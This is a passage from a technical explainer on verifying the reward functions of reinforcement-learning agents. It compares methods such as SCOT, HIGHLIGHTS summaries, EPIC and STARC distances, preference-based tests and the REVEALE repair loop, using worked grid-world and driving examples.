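2. Generate candidate trajectories by following the optimal policy from the possible starting states.
3. For each trajectory, list which of the remaining inequalities its states and actions imply.
4. Select the trajectory that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until every inequality is covered.

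For a verification test, the tester asks the agent what it would do in each state along the selected trajectories. In the fork example, any optimal trajectory from the start passes through the fork, so the tester sees the robot choose the long branch.

Some trajectories are much more informative than others. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of six cells, one of them grey, where the agent must reach the top left corner. One demonstration shows that neither colour has a positive weight and that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. A demonstration from the top right corner rules this out, because the agent takes a longer route to avoid the grey cell. That single trajectory gives the same information about the weights as the entire optimal policy.

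Selecting the trajectories is a set cover problem, in which the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Checking every combination is impractical because 100 candidate trajectories have about 10³⁰ subsets. A faster method is to repeatedly take the trajectory that covers the most inequalities not yet covered, but this may select more trajectories than necessary. Suppose there are six inequalities, and three trajectories cover {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 5, 6}. The method takes the third trajectory first because it covers four inequalities, and then needs both of the others, even though the first two would have been enough. Brown and Niekum give an approximation guarantee of 1 − 1/e, which means that for a fixed number of trajectories, this method covers at least 63% as many inequalities as the best possible selection.

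SCOT is an alternative to a 2012 algorithm by Cakmak and Lopes, which measures reward ambiguity as a volume. That algorithm draws random weight vectors, counts how many fit the demonstrations so far, and adds the trajectory that reduces this number the most. It fails when the demonstrations include two equally good actions in the same state, because the weights must then satisfy an equation instead of an inequality. With three features, this confines them to a plane. A plane has no volume, so the algorithm measures no ambiguity and stops, even though infinitely many different rewards may remain. SCOT avoids this problem because it counts inequalities instead of measuring volume.

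SCOT requires the tester to ask about every state along a trajectory, including those that add nothing. A trajectory of 20 states takes 20 questions even if it covers only two inequalities. SCOT also covers only the states that the optimal policy reaches from the available starting states. If the car never starts in front of a lone dog and the optimal policy never leads to one, no candidate trajectory includes that situation.

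Ties are a problem for SCOT as well. Brown and Niekum state that a learner loses nothing by adopting any reward under which the teacher's policy is optimal, unless that reward is the same in every state. This is true only if the learner breaks ties in the same way as the teacher. The car with a dog weight of exactly −1 may break them differently.

### How the methods compare in grid worlds

Brown and colleagues compared the methods in random grid worlds, with 50 worlds for each setting. They created the agents by sampling 50 sets of reward weights and used a threshold of t = 0.2 for the action-gap test. The number of questions in that test grew with the size of the grid, as the 42-state example suggests it would, because a larger grid has more cells where the same mistake loses a lot of reward. The number of non-redundant inequalities depends mainly on the features and on how the agent can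 trade one for another, so there is no comparable reason for it to grow.

Some misaligned agents passed the tests that used only actions, but none passed the tests based on weights or preferences. The simulated agents were rational and used only known features, so these false passes come from the choice of states and from how little a single action reveals.

Errors in the agents' rewards may also have been easier to detect than errors in a real learned reward. Weights drawn at random often differ from the intended ones in ways that affect many states. A reward fitted to human data matches the human's judgment in most ordinary situations and tends to be wrong in a few unusual ones, as with the car and the lone dog. The false-pass rates in these experiments are therefore poor estimates for trained rewards.

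Brown and colleagues use the name "island navigation" for the grid world described earlier, in which water surrounds the white cells. Water is 49 points worse than a white cell, so if one of the four moves from a cell leads into water, that move alone adds about 12 points to the action gap. A threshold of 10 would therefore select every cell along the shore. But to find out whether the robot avoids water, the tester needs only the cell where crossing the water would save the most steps. A rational robot that walks around the water there will also do so wherever crossing would save fewer steps.

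Two questions are enough in island navigation, but the 42-state example needs three. In the 42-state example, a robot that prefers the goal to a white cell may either like or dislike white cells, so that needs a separate question. On the island, the robot can stay on white cells indefinitely, so asking whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more white cells covers both points. In the waiting example above, the corresponding condition is w_white < 0.01 × w_goal. With a goal weight of 50, a robot with a white weight of +0.3 meets this condition and goes straight to the goal even though its white weight has the wrong sign, but a robot with a white weight of +1 does not meet it.

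An independent reproduction supports the results. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the methods from scratch over about two months, with some advice from the original authors. They also extended the experiments to grid worlds with more actions and to rewards that depend non-linearly on the features. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports that the tests still had high accuracy and low rates of false passes and false failures with few questions.

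This is good evidence that the procedures work as described, but it doesn't remove the linearity assumption in general. If the tester knows the non-linear function, they can use its outputs as features. The difficult case is a reward whose form the tester hasn't anticipated. The reproduction also used only grid worlds and ran on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't show how the methods perform at a larger scale.

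### States the tester picks

People can often recognise an important state even when they can't write down a reward. In the Pong study by Huang and colleagues, participants judged in which of six game positions it was critical to take a particular action. They agreed on two positions, both with the ball about to reach the paddle. In the other four, the paddle had plenty of time.

A tester who chooses states by judgement lists the situations where an error would matter, decides what the agent should do in each, and tests the agent in them. This requires no Q* values and no model of how actions lead to states, but it does require someone who knows the task well. Huang and colleagues consider the responsibility and mental effort that critical states demand of people to be the main drawback of their own approach, even though it uses an algorithm to find the states.

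Testers typically err by leaving out an important state. Judging a position on a screen is easier than thinking of it, and the same participants reacted only weakly when an important state was missing from a display. A tester can guard against some omissions by going through the features one at a time and asking what the agent should do when only that feature is present. In the dog example, this immediately produces the situation with only a dog. Ten yes-or-no features produce only ten such situations, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. However, this method can't reveal a feature that is missing from the list.

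It is unclear how much better it is to choose states by human judgement than at random. Huang and colleagues compared random states with states computed from the robot's policy, but neither they nor Mahmud and colleagues compared random states with states that a person chose.

### Summaries of an agent's policy

An algorithm can also use the agent's own values to choose states, then show a person what the agent does in them. Researchers call this policy summarisation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a summary as k short trajectories, each consisting of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them.

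A widely used algorithm of this kind is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which still uses it as a baseline, gives its measure of a state's importance as

I(s) = maxₐ Q^π(s, a) − minₐ Q^π(s, a),

the difference between the best and worst actions according to the agent's own values. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and calculates I(s) at each step. If the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaces that one. The algorithm also stores the states just before and after, so that the viewer sees a short clip instead of a single frame.

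HIGHLIGHTS compares the best action with the worst, whereas the action gap compares the best action with the average. HIGHLIGHTS therefore gives a state an importance of 50 whether one or 199 of the car's 200 steering angles are disastrous. This is useful for finding states in which a single mistake would be serious. But in many tasks almost every state has some terrible action, such as steering into a wall, so the measure is little help in identifying which states require skill.

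HIGHLIGHTS doesn't require an intended reward, and the number of clips the viewer watches, k, is fixed in advance. But the selection depends on values that may be wrong. If the robot that values white cells at +1 visits all 42 states, its importance scores are 51 for a choice between a white cell and water, 49 for a choice between the goal and a white cell, and 1 for a choice among two or three white cells, so a five-state summary would show it avoiding water five times.

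For an aligned robot, the corresponding scores are 49, 51 and 1. Its summary would show it choosing the goal once and avoiding water four times. Nothing in either summary would look wrong. *I Don't Think So* (2021) makes the general point that if two agents act alike in the states they treat as important, their summaries can look similar even when one agent is far better overall. The paper proposes summarising the states where two agents disagree instead. In the example, such a summary would show the choice between two and three white cells. But to use this method as a verification test, the tester would need a second agent that they already trust.

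A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces repetition by comparing the importance of each new state with that of the most similar state already in the summary, instead of the least important one. Less important states can then stay in the summary if they differ enough from the rest. The viewer is therefore more likely to see an unusual situation, but the tester has to define what counts as similar.

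People do learn something from such summaries. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a study in which Amir and Amir showed people clips of three Pac-Man players with different amounts of training. Viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries ranked the players correctly, and the importance measure did better than the other summary methods tested. However, ranking players by skill is easier than finding a wrong reward, because more training usually improves play in many situations, while a wrong reward may affect only a few.

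Later work has widened the range of states that a summary can include. *Interestingness Elements* treats differences in value as too narrow a basis for explaining behaviour and adds further criteria. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes summaries built from landmarks, milestones that the agent tries to reach on the way to its goal. All these methods describe the agent's behaviour, so the tester still has to know what the agent should do.

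### How critical states affected people's trust

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether seeing critical states helps people judge a robot. They trained two simulated drivers, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000, and ran each for 10,000 time steps. They kept the 10% of states with the largest action gap according to the driver's own values. They grouped these states into ten clusters, using the output of the neural network's last hidden layer to measure similarity, and showed participants the most critical state from each cluster. The clustering reduces repetition, but participants never see a state whose gap is too small to make the top 10%.

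Huang and colleagues also considered a measure that needs only the policy. A state counts as critical if the entropy of the robot's action probabilities is low, meaning the robot strongly favours a few actions. This measure works only if training has encouraged the robot to act randomly when the choice makes little difference. Otherwise the robot may act just as decisively on an empty road as in an emergency. Because a policy can also look random when its behaviour is not, the value-based measure was more reliable in practice.

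The 60 participants were divided into three groups, and all of them saw both drivers. One group saw ten critical states for each driver, another saw each driver's behaviour in random states, and the third watched a minute of each driver's ordinary driving. Participants rated how much they trusted each driver and whether they would use it, then said how likely they would be to take control in each of nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

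Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more likely to take control from the worse driver. The trust ratings are much weaker evidence, because participants who saw critical states tended to rate the better driver higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did agree significantly more with the better driver about which states were critical. This makes sense, because little was at stake in two of the states that the worse driver treated as critical.

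Participants who saw critical states were also less likely than those in the other two groups to take control from either driver. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust, which may be right for the better driver. More trust in the worse driver is harder to justify, because it failed in traffic situations simple enough for the better one to handle. Showing people critical states can help them tell two robots apart while also making them more comfortable with both.

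The Pong study shows a related problem. Its participants either saw one of five sets of critical states or read only that the player wins 95% of the time. Almost half of those who saw a fully correct set would still have taken control in a critical position similar to one they had just seen the player handle correctly.

### How people generalise from the states they see

A person who watches an agent in a few states has to guess what it will do in the others, and the best states to show depend on how the person guesses. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) considers two ways a person might do this. The person might infer the agent's goal and predict that it will pursue it, which is informal inverse reinforcement learning. Or the person might expect the agent to do what it did in the most similar state, which is imitation learning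 and involves no idea of a goal.

Lage and colleagues used SCOT with a fixed number of states to build summaries for viewers who infer goals. For viewers who rely on similarity, they used an algorithm that repeatedly adds the state that most reduces the number of wrong predictions elsewhere. They tested both kinds of summary on both kinds of simulated viewer in a 9 × 9 grid world, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment.

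Predictions were usually best when the summary matched the viewer. In the two exceptions, a mismatched summary did about as well by at least one measure. Inferring the goal produced more accurate predictions in the grid world, while relying on similarity did so in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator.

They also recruited 147 people online. Each person saw a summary of either the grid world (24 states) or the HIV simulator (12 states) and predicted the agent's actions in other states. People generalised differently in the two settings, and matching the summary to how they generalised improved their predictions in some cases.

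This matters for any test in which a person judges, rather than calculates, what the results imply for untested states. ARP-bb and SCOT select states that are informative to someone who reasons about the agent's reward. A tester who relies on similarity between states could watch the robot answer all three questions in the 42-state example and draw no conclusion about a choice between four white cells and six, although the weights determine the robot's choice. That tester needs to calculate what the answers imply or see more examples of each kind of choice.

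## What to ask, and what counts as a pass

After choosing a state, the tester has to choose a question. In the state with the lone dog, they can check the car's reward for driving on, ask which of two short drives scores higher, or ask what the car would do. These questions require different things of the agent and of the person judging the answers, and a good reward function can fail the test if the tester chooses the wrong one.

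### What each question requires

An agent can answer a question about a reward number only if it can report its reward. The person judging the answer must also know the correct number on the agent's scale, and few people could say whether driving past a dog should score −10 or −12.

Comparing two trajectories is easier for the person, who watches both and picks one, but people tend to be inconsistent when the two are about equally good. The agent needs a way to score a whole trajectory.

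A question about actions requires only a policy, so it works when the tester cannot see the reward. But the person has to know the best action, which may depend on events many steps later. The answer also reflects how well training worked, so a good reward looks bad if training goes badly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) raise this problem in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where they discuss the usual practice of training a policy on a learned reward and watching what it does.

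A bad reward can also produce good behavior in some situations. Suppose a person ranks three destinations A, B, C, from best to worst, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B. It goes to A until a closed road makes A unreachable. Then it goes to C instead of B.

| Question | What the agent needs | What the person needs | How a good reward can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reward number right? | a reward it can report | the right number, on the same scale | different scale, or shaping |
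| Which trajectory is better? | a way to score trajectories | a judgement between two clips | close calls, or clips that start or end in different states |
| What would you do here? | a policy | the best action | poor training |

Brown and colleagues sort testing problems by whether each side can state its reward or can only answer questions and act. The case where neither side can state its reward motivates their work, but they can prove the least about it.

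### Why raw numbers mislead

One example is a chain of three states, s₀, s₁ and a goal, with no discount. The intended reward is 10 for the move from s₁ to the goal and 0 for every other move. The learned reward includes potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, with Φ = 10 at s₁ and 0 at the other two states.

| Move | Intended reward | Shaping | Learned reward |
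|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| s₁ to the goal | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| s₁ back to s₀ | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The route from s₀ to the goal earns 10 points under both rewards. The agent gains nothing by going back and forth, because each time it returns to s₀ it loses the 10 points it earned by leaving. But a tester who checks only the last step fails the learned reward, because they expect 10 there and see 0.

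Without a discount, this only works if the task continues until the agent reaches the goal, since an agent that stopped at s₁ would keep its 10 points. A discount removes this requirement. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 9 points for reaching s₁ and subtracts 1 for every further step there, and the discounted penalties add up to exactly 9.

Differences in scale cause a similar problem. Brown and colleagues considered asking an agent for its critical states and comparing them with the tester's. They rejected the idea because an agent that behaves correctly can have action gaps of any size, so no single threshold would work for both the agent and the tester.

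Two reward functions can also have nearly equal values and still rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward with very small values and its negative. If every reward lies between −0.01 and 0.01, flipping all the signs changes no value by more than 0.02.

Two reward functions can also differ harmlessly when an action's outcome is random. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 5 in either state, and another gives 4 in one and 6 in the other. The expected reward is 5 under both, so every policy scores the same, but a tester who compared the individual values would count two errors. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of this kind of redistribution, shaping and multiplication by a positive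 number.

The aligned reward polytope allows for differences in scale, because doubling the learned weights doubles the left-hand side of every inequality without changing its sign. It also allows for shaping if the features can express it, since shaping changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Comparing individual numbers is risky because it doesn't allow for either difference.

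### Standardising rewards before comparing them

A tester who has an intended reward can also remove the harmless differences first and then compare the two functions as wholes. Gleave and colleagues do this with a measure called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). Its first stage replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the tester chooses. The formula adds the average reward for leaving the next state, and subtracts the average for leaving the current state and the average over all moves. Any shaping then cancels.

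Suppose the chain's three states are equally likely and the intended reward is 0 for jumps that the chain doesn't allow. The intended reward averages 0 for leaving the goal, 10/3 for leaving s₁, and 10/9 over all moves, so the last step becomes 10 + 0 − 10/3 − 10/9, or about 5.6. For the learned reward, these averages are 10/3, −10/3 and 10/9, so the last step becomes 0 + 10/3 + 10/3 − 10/9, also about 5.6. The first step also matches, at about 2.2 under both rewards, so the tester no longer sees a discrepancy.

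The second stage removes scale by computing the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to a maximum of 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this kind of measure is a pseudometric, meaning that two rewards can have a distance of 0 even though their numbers differ.

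The result depends on which transitions the tester includes. The dog example shows this if we compare only the rewards for driving on and skip the first stage. Over the two situations in the training data, the intended and learned rewards are identical, so the distance is 0, and a tester who drew the transitions from that data would pass the faulty car. Over all four situations, weighted equally, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38.

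Broad coverage also has drawbacks. To standardise the chain, the tester had to look up the reward for impossible jumps, such as one from the goal back to s₀. The training data for a learned reward contains no such jumps, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that the reward's values there are inaccurate. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward, even if the transitions change. But the limit is proportional to a factor K, which measures how much more often a transition occurs under the optimal policies than in the chosen distribution. With uniform coverage of 10,000 states and four actions, K can be as high as 400 million, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

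The STARC measures (standardised reward comparison) use the environment's real transitions instead. In one version, the tester picks any fixed policy π, computes its values under the reward in question, and replaces that reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ now follows the real transition probabilities. The tester then divides by the size of the result to remove scale, and measures the distance.

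For the chain, let π be the policy of returning to s₀ and staying there. Its value is 0 everywhere under the intended reward, so standardising leaves that reward unchanged. Under the learned reward, its value is −10 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere. Standardising the learned reward gives 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 for the last step and 10 − 0 − 10 = 0 for the first, which match the intended rewards.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and that EPIC gives neither under their definition of loss. But the tester has to know the environment's transition probabilities to use STARC, and the result holds only for that environment. STARC is therefore the better choice for a car that will stay on the roads where the tester measured the distance. EPIC supports a weaker claim about roads that may change.

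Both measures need a reference reward, so a tester who can't write one can't use them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that such a tester could train several rewards with different methods or data and trust the largest group that agree, because separate methods reached a similar answer. This works only if the methods don't all miss the same cases. For example, if none of the training drives include a lone dog, every reward could make the same mistake about lone dogs.

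### Ranking trajectories

A person's own rankings can replace the reference reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, score a reward by how well it reproduces a person's ranking of trajectories. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and Y₀ counts those that only the person does. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

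In their example, a reward function gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A sensible person would rank these three outcomes in the same order. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which puts it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on five of the six pairs of options, so σ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

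Without the gamble, the reward would have scored a perfect 1, and so would a reward with a crash penalty of −1 or −5,000, because ranking guaranteed outcomes reveals only their order. To find out whether a penalty is large enough, the tester has to include a risky option. Here, the reward favours staying parked only if a crash scores below −90.

The tester also has to choose pairs whose ranking shaping can't change. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping is guaranteed to preserve rankings of infinite trajectories only if the trajectories have the same starting-state distribution. In the chain, the intended reward ranks the step from s₁ to the goal above the step from s₀ to s₁, but the shaped reward reverses that ranking. A clip's last state matters too, because shaping adds that state's discounted potential and subtracts the first state's potential. If two clips have the same length,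 first state and last state, the shaping cancels exactly.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 people who work with or study reinforcement learning. An agent in a 4 × 4 grid must find food and water, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. A choice was correct if agents trained on the chosen function performed better.

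| What participants saw about each reward | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The reward function alone | 65% |
| The reward function and its score | 93% |
| The reward function, its score and a plot of the rankings | 95% |

When given only the reward function, 55% of participants did no better than chance. This is good evidence against asking people whether a reward's numbers look right, because these participants had the training to read them and the function depended on only two yes-or-no properties, hunger and thirst.

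The evidence for the score itself is weaker. The study was small, and the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the mistakes a person would make. The comparison also left out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

In the same grid, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200. The researchers took their trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, to get varied behaviour. They warn that trajectories from one region can miss errors elsewhere.

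### When people rate what a state leads to

The person's answers so far have been about reward, but someone who rates s₁ highly because it is next to the goal is describing its value. If an algorithm records that rating as a reward of 10 for entering s₁, the agent loses nothing when it leaves. It can earn 10 points per round trip by moving back and forth between s₀ and s₁, so it has no incentive to reach the goal.

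The harmless shaped reward also gives 10 for entering s₁, so a tester who checks only that move cannot tell it from the faulty reward. Checking the move back distinguishes them, because the shaped reward subtracts 10 for that move and the faulty one subtracts nothing.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how much damage this confusion can do in a world with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with only a small probability p at each step.
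- The instrumental goal comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose p = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 5 instead of −1, because good things come after it. Under the learned reward, staying there scores 5 per step, while moving on scores about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and earns −1 per step under the intended reward, which is the worst average possible in this world.

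The paper models the learned reward as a mixture of (1 − β) parts reward and β parts value, and calls β the degree of confusion. It proves that for any fixed β above zero, the agent stays at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and p is small enough.

Ordinary preference learning can produce a value function instead of a reward function. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of its last state, but the algorithm assumes they only add up the rewards. If it receives unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states, it learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world with p = 0.01, an agent trained on this learned function gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01.

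The theorem about slight confusion covers only this constructed world. According to the paper, other environments are also vulnerable if their high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state with low reward but high value is easy to revisit. Both conditions hold in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent with a learned reward reached the top of the ladder and stayed there.

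A tester can reduce the problem by comparing trajectories that run to the end of the task, because the person then has nothing left to anticipate. If that would take too long, the tester can use clips that end in the same state, so that the person expects the same thing to happen next in both. Matching the end states also fits the rule for avoiding the effects of shaping, although it excludes many informative pairs.

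Rewording the question might also help, but the results so far are mixed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments with questions reworded to bring people's preferences closer to what the learning algorithm assumes. When the question focused on how the expected return changed during a clip, the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour more often than with the ordinary question. When it focused on regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible, results improved with larger datasets but were the same or worse with smaller ones.

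### A test for someone who can't write the reward down

Brown and colleagues combine these elements into a procedure for a person who can only say which of two trajectories they prefer:

1. Elicit preferences. An algorithm shows the person pairs of trajectories that it expects to be informative. From the answers, it estimates a probability distribution over the reward weights.
2. Remove duplicates. These algorithms sometimes repeat a question because they allow for human error.
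3. Drop close calls. The average of the weights gives an estimated difference in value between the two trajectories. If it is below ε, the question goes.
4. Remove redundant questions, using the same linear programming as for the aligned reward polytope.

An agent passes if it agrees with the person on every question that remains.

For the first step, a tester could use the newer process described in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), which helps non-experts turn a task description into measurable reward terms and then fits the weights by asking for preferences. The process maintains a region of weights that contains no conflicts and narrows it to a chosen tolerance. It produces a written reward, so a tester who completes it could also use the methods that require one.

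The third step sets how strict the test is. In the example with 42 states, the choice between two and three white cells makes a difference of only about 1 point. With ε = 5, the test drops that question, and the robot that values white cells at +1 passes. Brown and colleagues also describe a more cautious version that keeps a question only if the difference very probably exceeds ε. It gave similar results, so they used the simpler version.

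The procedure can fail a safe car because it reuses questions that an algorithm chose for learning. Many of them compare two bad trajectories, such as hitting a wall and hitting a parked car. A car that would avoid both still fails if it disagrees with the person about which is worse. Brown and colleagues also tried generating extra questions at random and answering them with the average weights. This produced so many comparisons between bad trajectories that almost no reward passed. They suggest comparing the best trajectory under the estimated weights with random worse ones, but leave this to future work.

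### How the driving tests were scored

Brown and colleagues tried the procedure in a driving simulator, first with a simulated person whose answers came from a known reward. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 and 100 preferences. Accuracy improved with more preferences, but the gain above 50 was small. The best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of these needed only six of the original 100 questions.

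The six-question test is encouraging but probably not typical. The experiment covered about 2,000 combinations (four numbers of preferences, 51 values of ε and ten repetitions), and some were likely to do unusually well.

The labels are a more serious limitation. To measure the short test's accuracy, the researchers needed to know which rewards were really aligned, so they counted a reward as aligned if it agreed with the true reward on every question from the elicitation stage that met the ε threshold, out of a pool of more than 1,000. A perfect score therefore means that six questions predicted the result of a much longer test of the same kind. If no question in the pool involved a particular dangerous situation, a reward that was wrong about that situation would count as aligned, and the short test would be scored as correct for passing it.

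They also drew the candidate rewards at random around the true one and adjusted the spread until roughly half were aligned. As in the grid worlds, the errors in these candidates may not resemble those of a trained reward.

In the pilot study, the researchers answered the questions themselves and had no true reward to supply the labels. They instead computed the best trajectory under each candidate reward and labelled the reward as aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They call this method "unjustified" because it doesn't test the reward in states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

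If the trajectory happened to contain a human with a dog, the car that ignores lone dogs would stop, and the researchers would wrongly label its reward as aligned. The test would then be marked wrong for failing the car and right for passing it. The 72% accuracy could therefore understate or overstate how well the test detects misaligned rewards. It is also the best result among the values of ε that the researchers tried, so a tester who had to choose ε in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

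### Choosing ε

Raising ε can only make the test easier to pass, because it removes questions, and an agent that agreed with the person on every question will also agree on any subset. As ε rises, false failures can therefore only decrease and false passes can only increase.

At ε = 0, the test includes questions where the two trajectories are almost equally good. People answer these unreliably, and an acceptable agent may well disagree with their answers. In the pilot study, raising ε at first improved accuracy because it removed such questions. By about ε = 1, most of the aligned rewards passed. Each further increase added more false passes than it removed false failures. If ε were so large that no questions remained, every agent would pass.

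The most accurate value isn't always the best one to use. Suppose a tester has 100 aligned and 100 misaligned agents and compares two settings:

| Setting | False passes | False failures | Accuracy | Cost if a false pass is 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ε | 10 | 40 | 75% | 140 |
| High ε | 30 | 10 | 80% | 310 |

The higher ε is more accurate, but the lower one is clearly better for a car that might hit someone. Brown and colleagues also point out that one kind of error is often worse than the other. Because ε is a difference in estimated reward, the tester can't interpret a value of 1 without knowing the scale of the weights.

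Passing the test with a threshold of ε shows only that the agent ranked certain pairs of trajectories correctly. It does not prove that the agent is ε-value aligned in the formal sense, which would limit its loss from every state.

### Asking what behaviour the person expects

A person can also give a sincere answer that is wrong because they misunderstand how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person confuses the two. Any reward they would accept makes the agent press the switch they believe is safe, which leads to the unsafe state. They would reject a reward that led the agent to the safe state.

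No reward function works in both the person's picture of the world and the real one, so comparing the agent's reward with the person's can't show whether the agent is acceptable. But the person expects the agent to end up in the safe state, and that expectation makes sense in both. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore ask about outcomes directly, with questions of the form "do I need to avoid s?" and "do I need to visit s′?".

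Their algorithm starts with a reward that the person wrote and a model of what that person believes about the environment. It then works as follows:

1. In the person's model, find the states that no optimal policy visits. Any state the person wants the agent to avoid must be among them.
2. Find the states that every optimal policy visits. Any state the person wants the agent to reach must be among these.
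3. In the real environment, look for a policy that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second.
4. If there is none, ask the person about the states that cause the conflict, update the lists and try again.

The algorithm asks questions only when it cannot satisfy both lists in the real environment. Across five kinds of grid world, it asked between about 1 and 14 questions on average, with the highest average on an 11 × 11 grid. The researchers compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about a single true reward. The simplified version's policies violated between about one and six expectations on average, whereas any policy the new algorithm returns meets all of them.

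That guarantee assumes the person answers correctly and that the model of their beliefs is accurate. In the experiments, a program that knew the true lists gave the answers, so the study doesn't show whether people can answer such questions reliably. Each question also concerns a single state, so the answers don't reveal how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a puddle.

The list of questions can also be short because the person wrote the reward and expected its optimal policies to do what they want. Nobody has endorsed a learned reward's optimal policies in this way. A tester could still ask which states the agent should avoid or visit, but would have to start with a longer list.

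## Asking the agent to explain its reward, and repairing it

Most of the tests described so far end with a pass or fail. A tester who fails the car that ignores lone dogs knows something is wrong with its reward, but not how to correct it. REVEALE, short for "reward verification and learning using explanations", adds a repair step. The agent explains its reward in a chosen state, the tester judges the explanation, and an algorithm uses that judgement to revise the reward.

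### What an attribution reveals

When a human and a dog are in the road, the learned and intended rewards for driving on are both −20, so a tester who checks only the total finds nothing wrong. But the learned reward gets the whole −20 from the human, while the intended reward gets −10 from each. A feature attribution shows this difference by listing each feature's contribution. For the faulty car, the contributions of the human and the dog are (−20, 0), and a tester who wants the car to stop for dogs can see that the zero is wrong. The tester still needs to know that dogs matter, but doesn't have to think of testing a state with only a dog in the road.

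Mahmud and colleagues use three kinds of attribution:

- Gradient: how fast the reward changes as each feature changes slightly, ∂R/∂φᵢ. For the faulty car this is (−20, 0).
- LIME: an algorithm samples states similar to the one in question, looks up their rewards and fits a weighted sum of the features to them. The fitted weights are the explanation.
- Saliency map: the gradient without its signs, here (20, 0).

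For a linear reward, LIME and the gradient both give the same list of weights in every state. The tester could ask about an empty road and still see that the dog has zero weight in the reward. The choice of critical states can affect these explanations only if the reward is non-linear.

### The repair loop

The algorithm, called ILV (iterative learning and verification), starts with ranked trajectories and a set of test states. The tester can choose the states from the training data or draw them from it at random. ILV then works as follows:

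1. Compute a probability distribution over reward functions from the rankings, and select the most probable reward.
2. At each test state, show the tester this reward's value and attribution.
3. If the tester approves, record the attribution as exactly right.
4. If the tester rejects it, ask for the correct attribution. A tester who can't supply one sees the attribution of another reward, drawn from the distribution, and says which of the two is closer to the right reasoning.
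5. If the tester approved at every state, accept the reward. Otherwise, update the distribution with the new feedback, select the most probable reward again and return to step 2.

The update follows Bayes' rule:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R),

where D is the ranked trajectories and C is the tester's feedback. P(R) is how probable each reward was at the start, and P(D | R) is how well it explains the rankings. For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero if the reward conflicts with any of the feedback, and the same positive number for all the others. An approved or corrected attribution rules out every reward with a different attribution. A ranking rules out every reward whose own attribution is closer to the one the tester liked less.

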